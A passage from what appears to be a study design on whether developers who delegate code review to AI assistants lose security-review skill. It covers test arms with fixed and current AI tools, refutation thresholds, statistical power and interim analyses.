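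For the assisted test, developers could review half of the changes with the same AI model every year and half with that year's best tool. An open-weight model would suit the first half because researchers can keep a copy that no company could withdraw or update. Results with this fixed model would show whether the developer had changed. Results with the current tool would show how well she could do in her job. Researchers should also score each tool alone, as Gan and Gan recommend. If a developer and her tool together find no more flaws than the tool does alone, her review adds nothing on that test.

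### What result would refute the claim

Before the study starts, researchers should decide how large a loss would matter, for example 0.2 standard deviations. The decay hypothesis would fail for these developers if, after five years, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between heavy and light delegators ruled out a loss that large. With 392 people left in each group, the interval would extend about 0.14 standard deviations in each direction, so heavy delegators could score at most 0.06 below light ones for the hypothesis to fail. If delegation caused no loss, the study would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.2.

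Finding no difference between the two groups would be meaningful only if professional security reviewers scored clearly higher on the test than other developers and the logs confirmed that the groups had delegated different amounts of work to AI assistants. Otherwise, the groups might score alike because the test measured skill poorly or because they had come to work in the same way.

If developers who delegate heavily to AI assistants did lose skill, researchers could gauge how serious the loss was by giving them a one-day refresher and testing them again. If the refresher restored their skill, employers could fix the problem cheaply.

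The study could produce a useful warning before the five years were over. After two years, about 770 people would remain in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.14. If skill faded by a tenth a year, as in the earlier model, a little under half of the five-year loss would have appeared by then. The researchers could probably detect a loss that would reach 0.3 or more by year five, but they would have to wait longer to detect or rule out a loss of 0.2.
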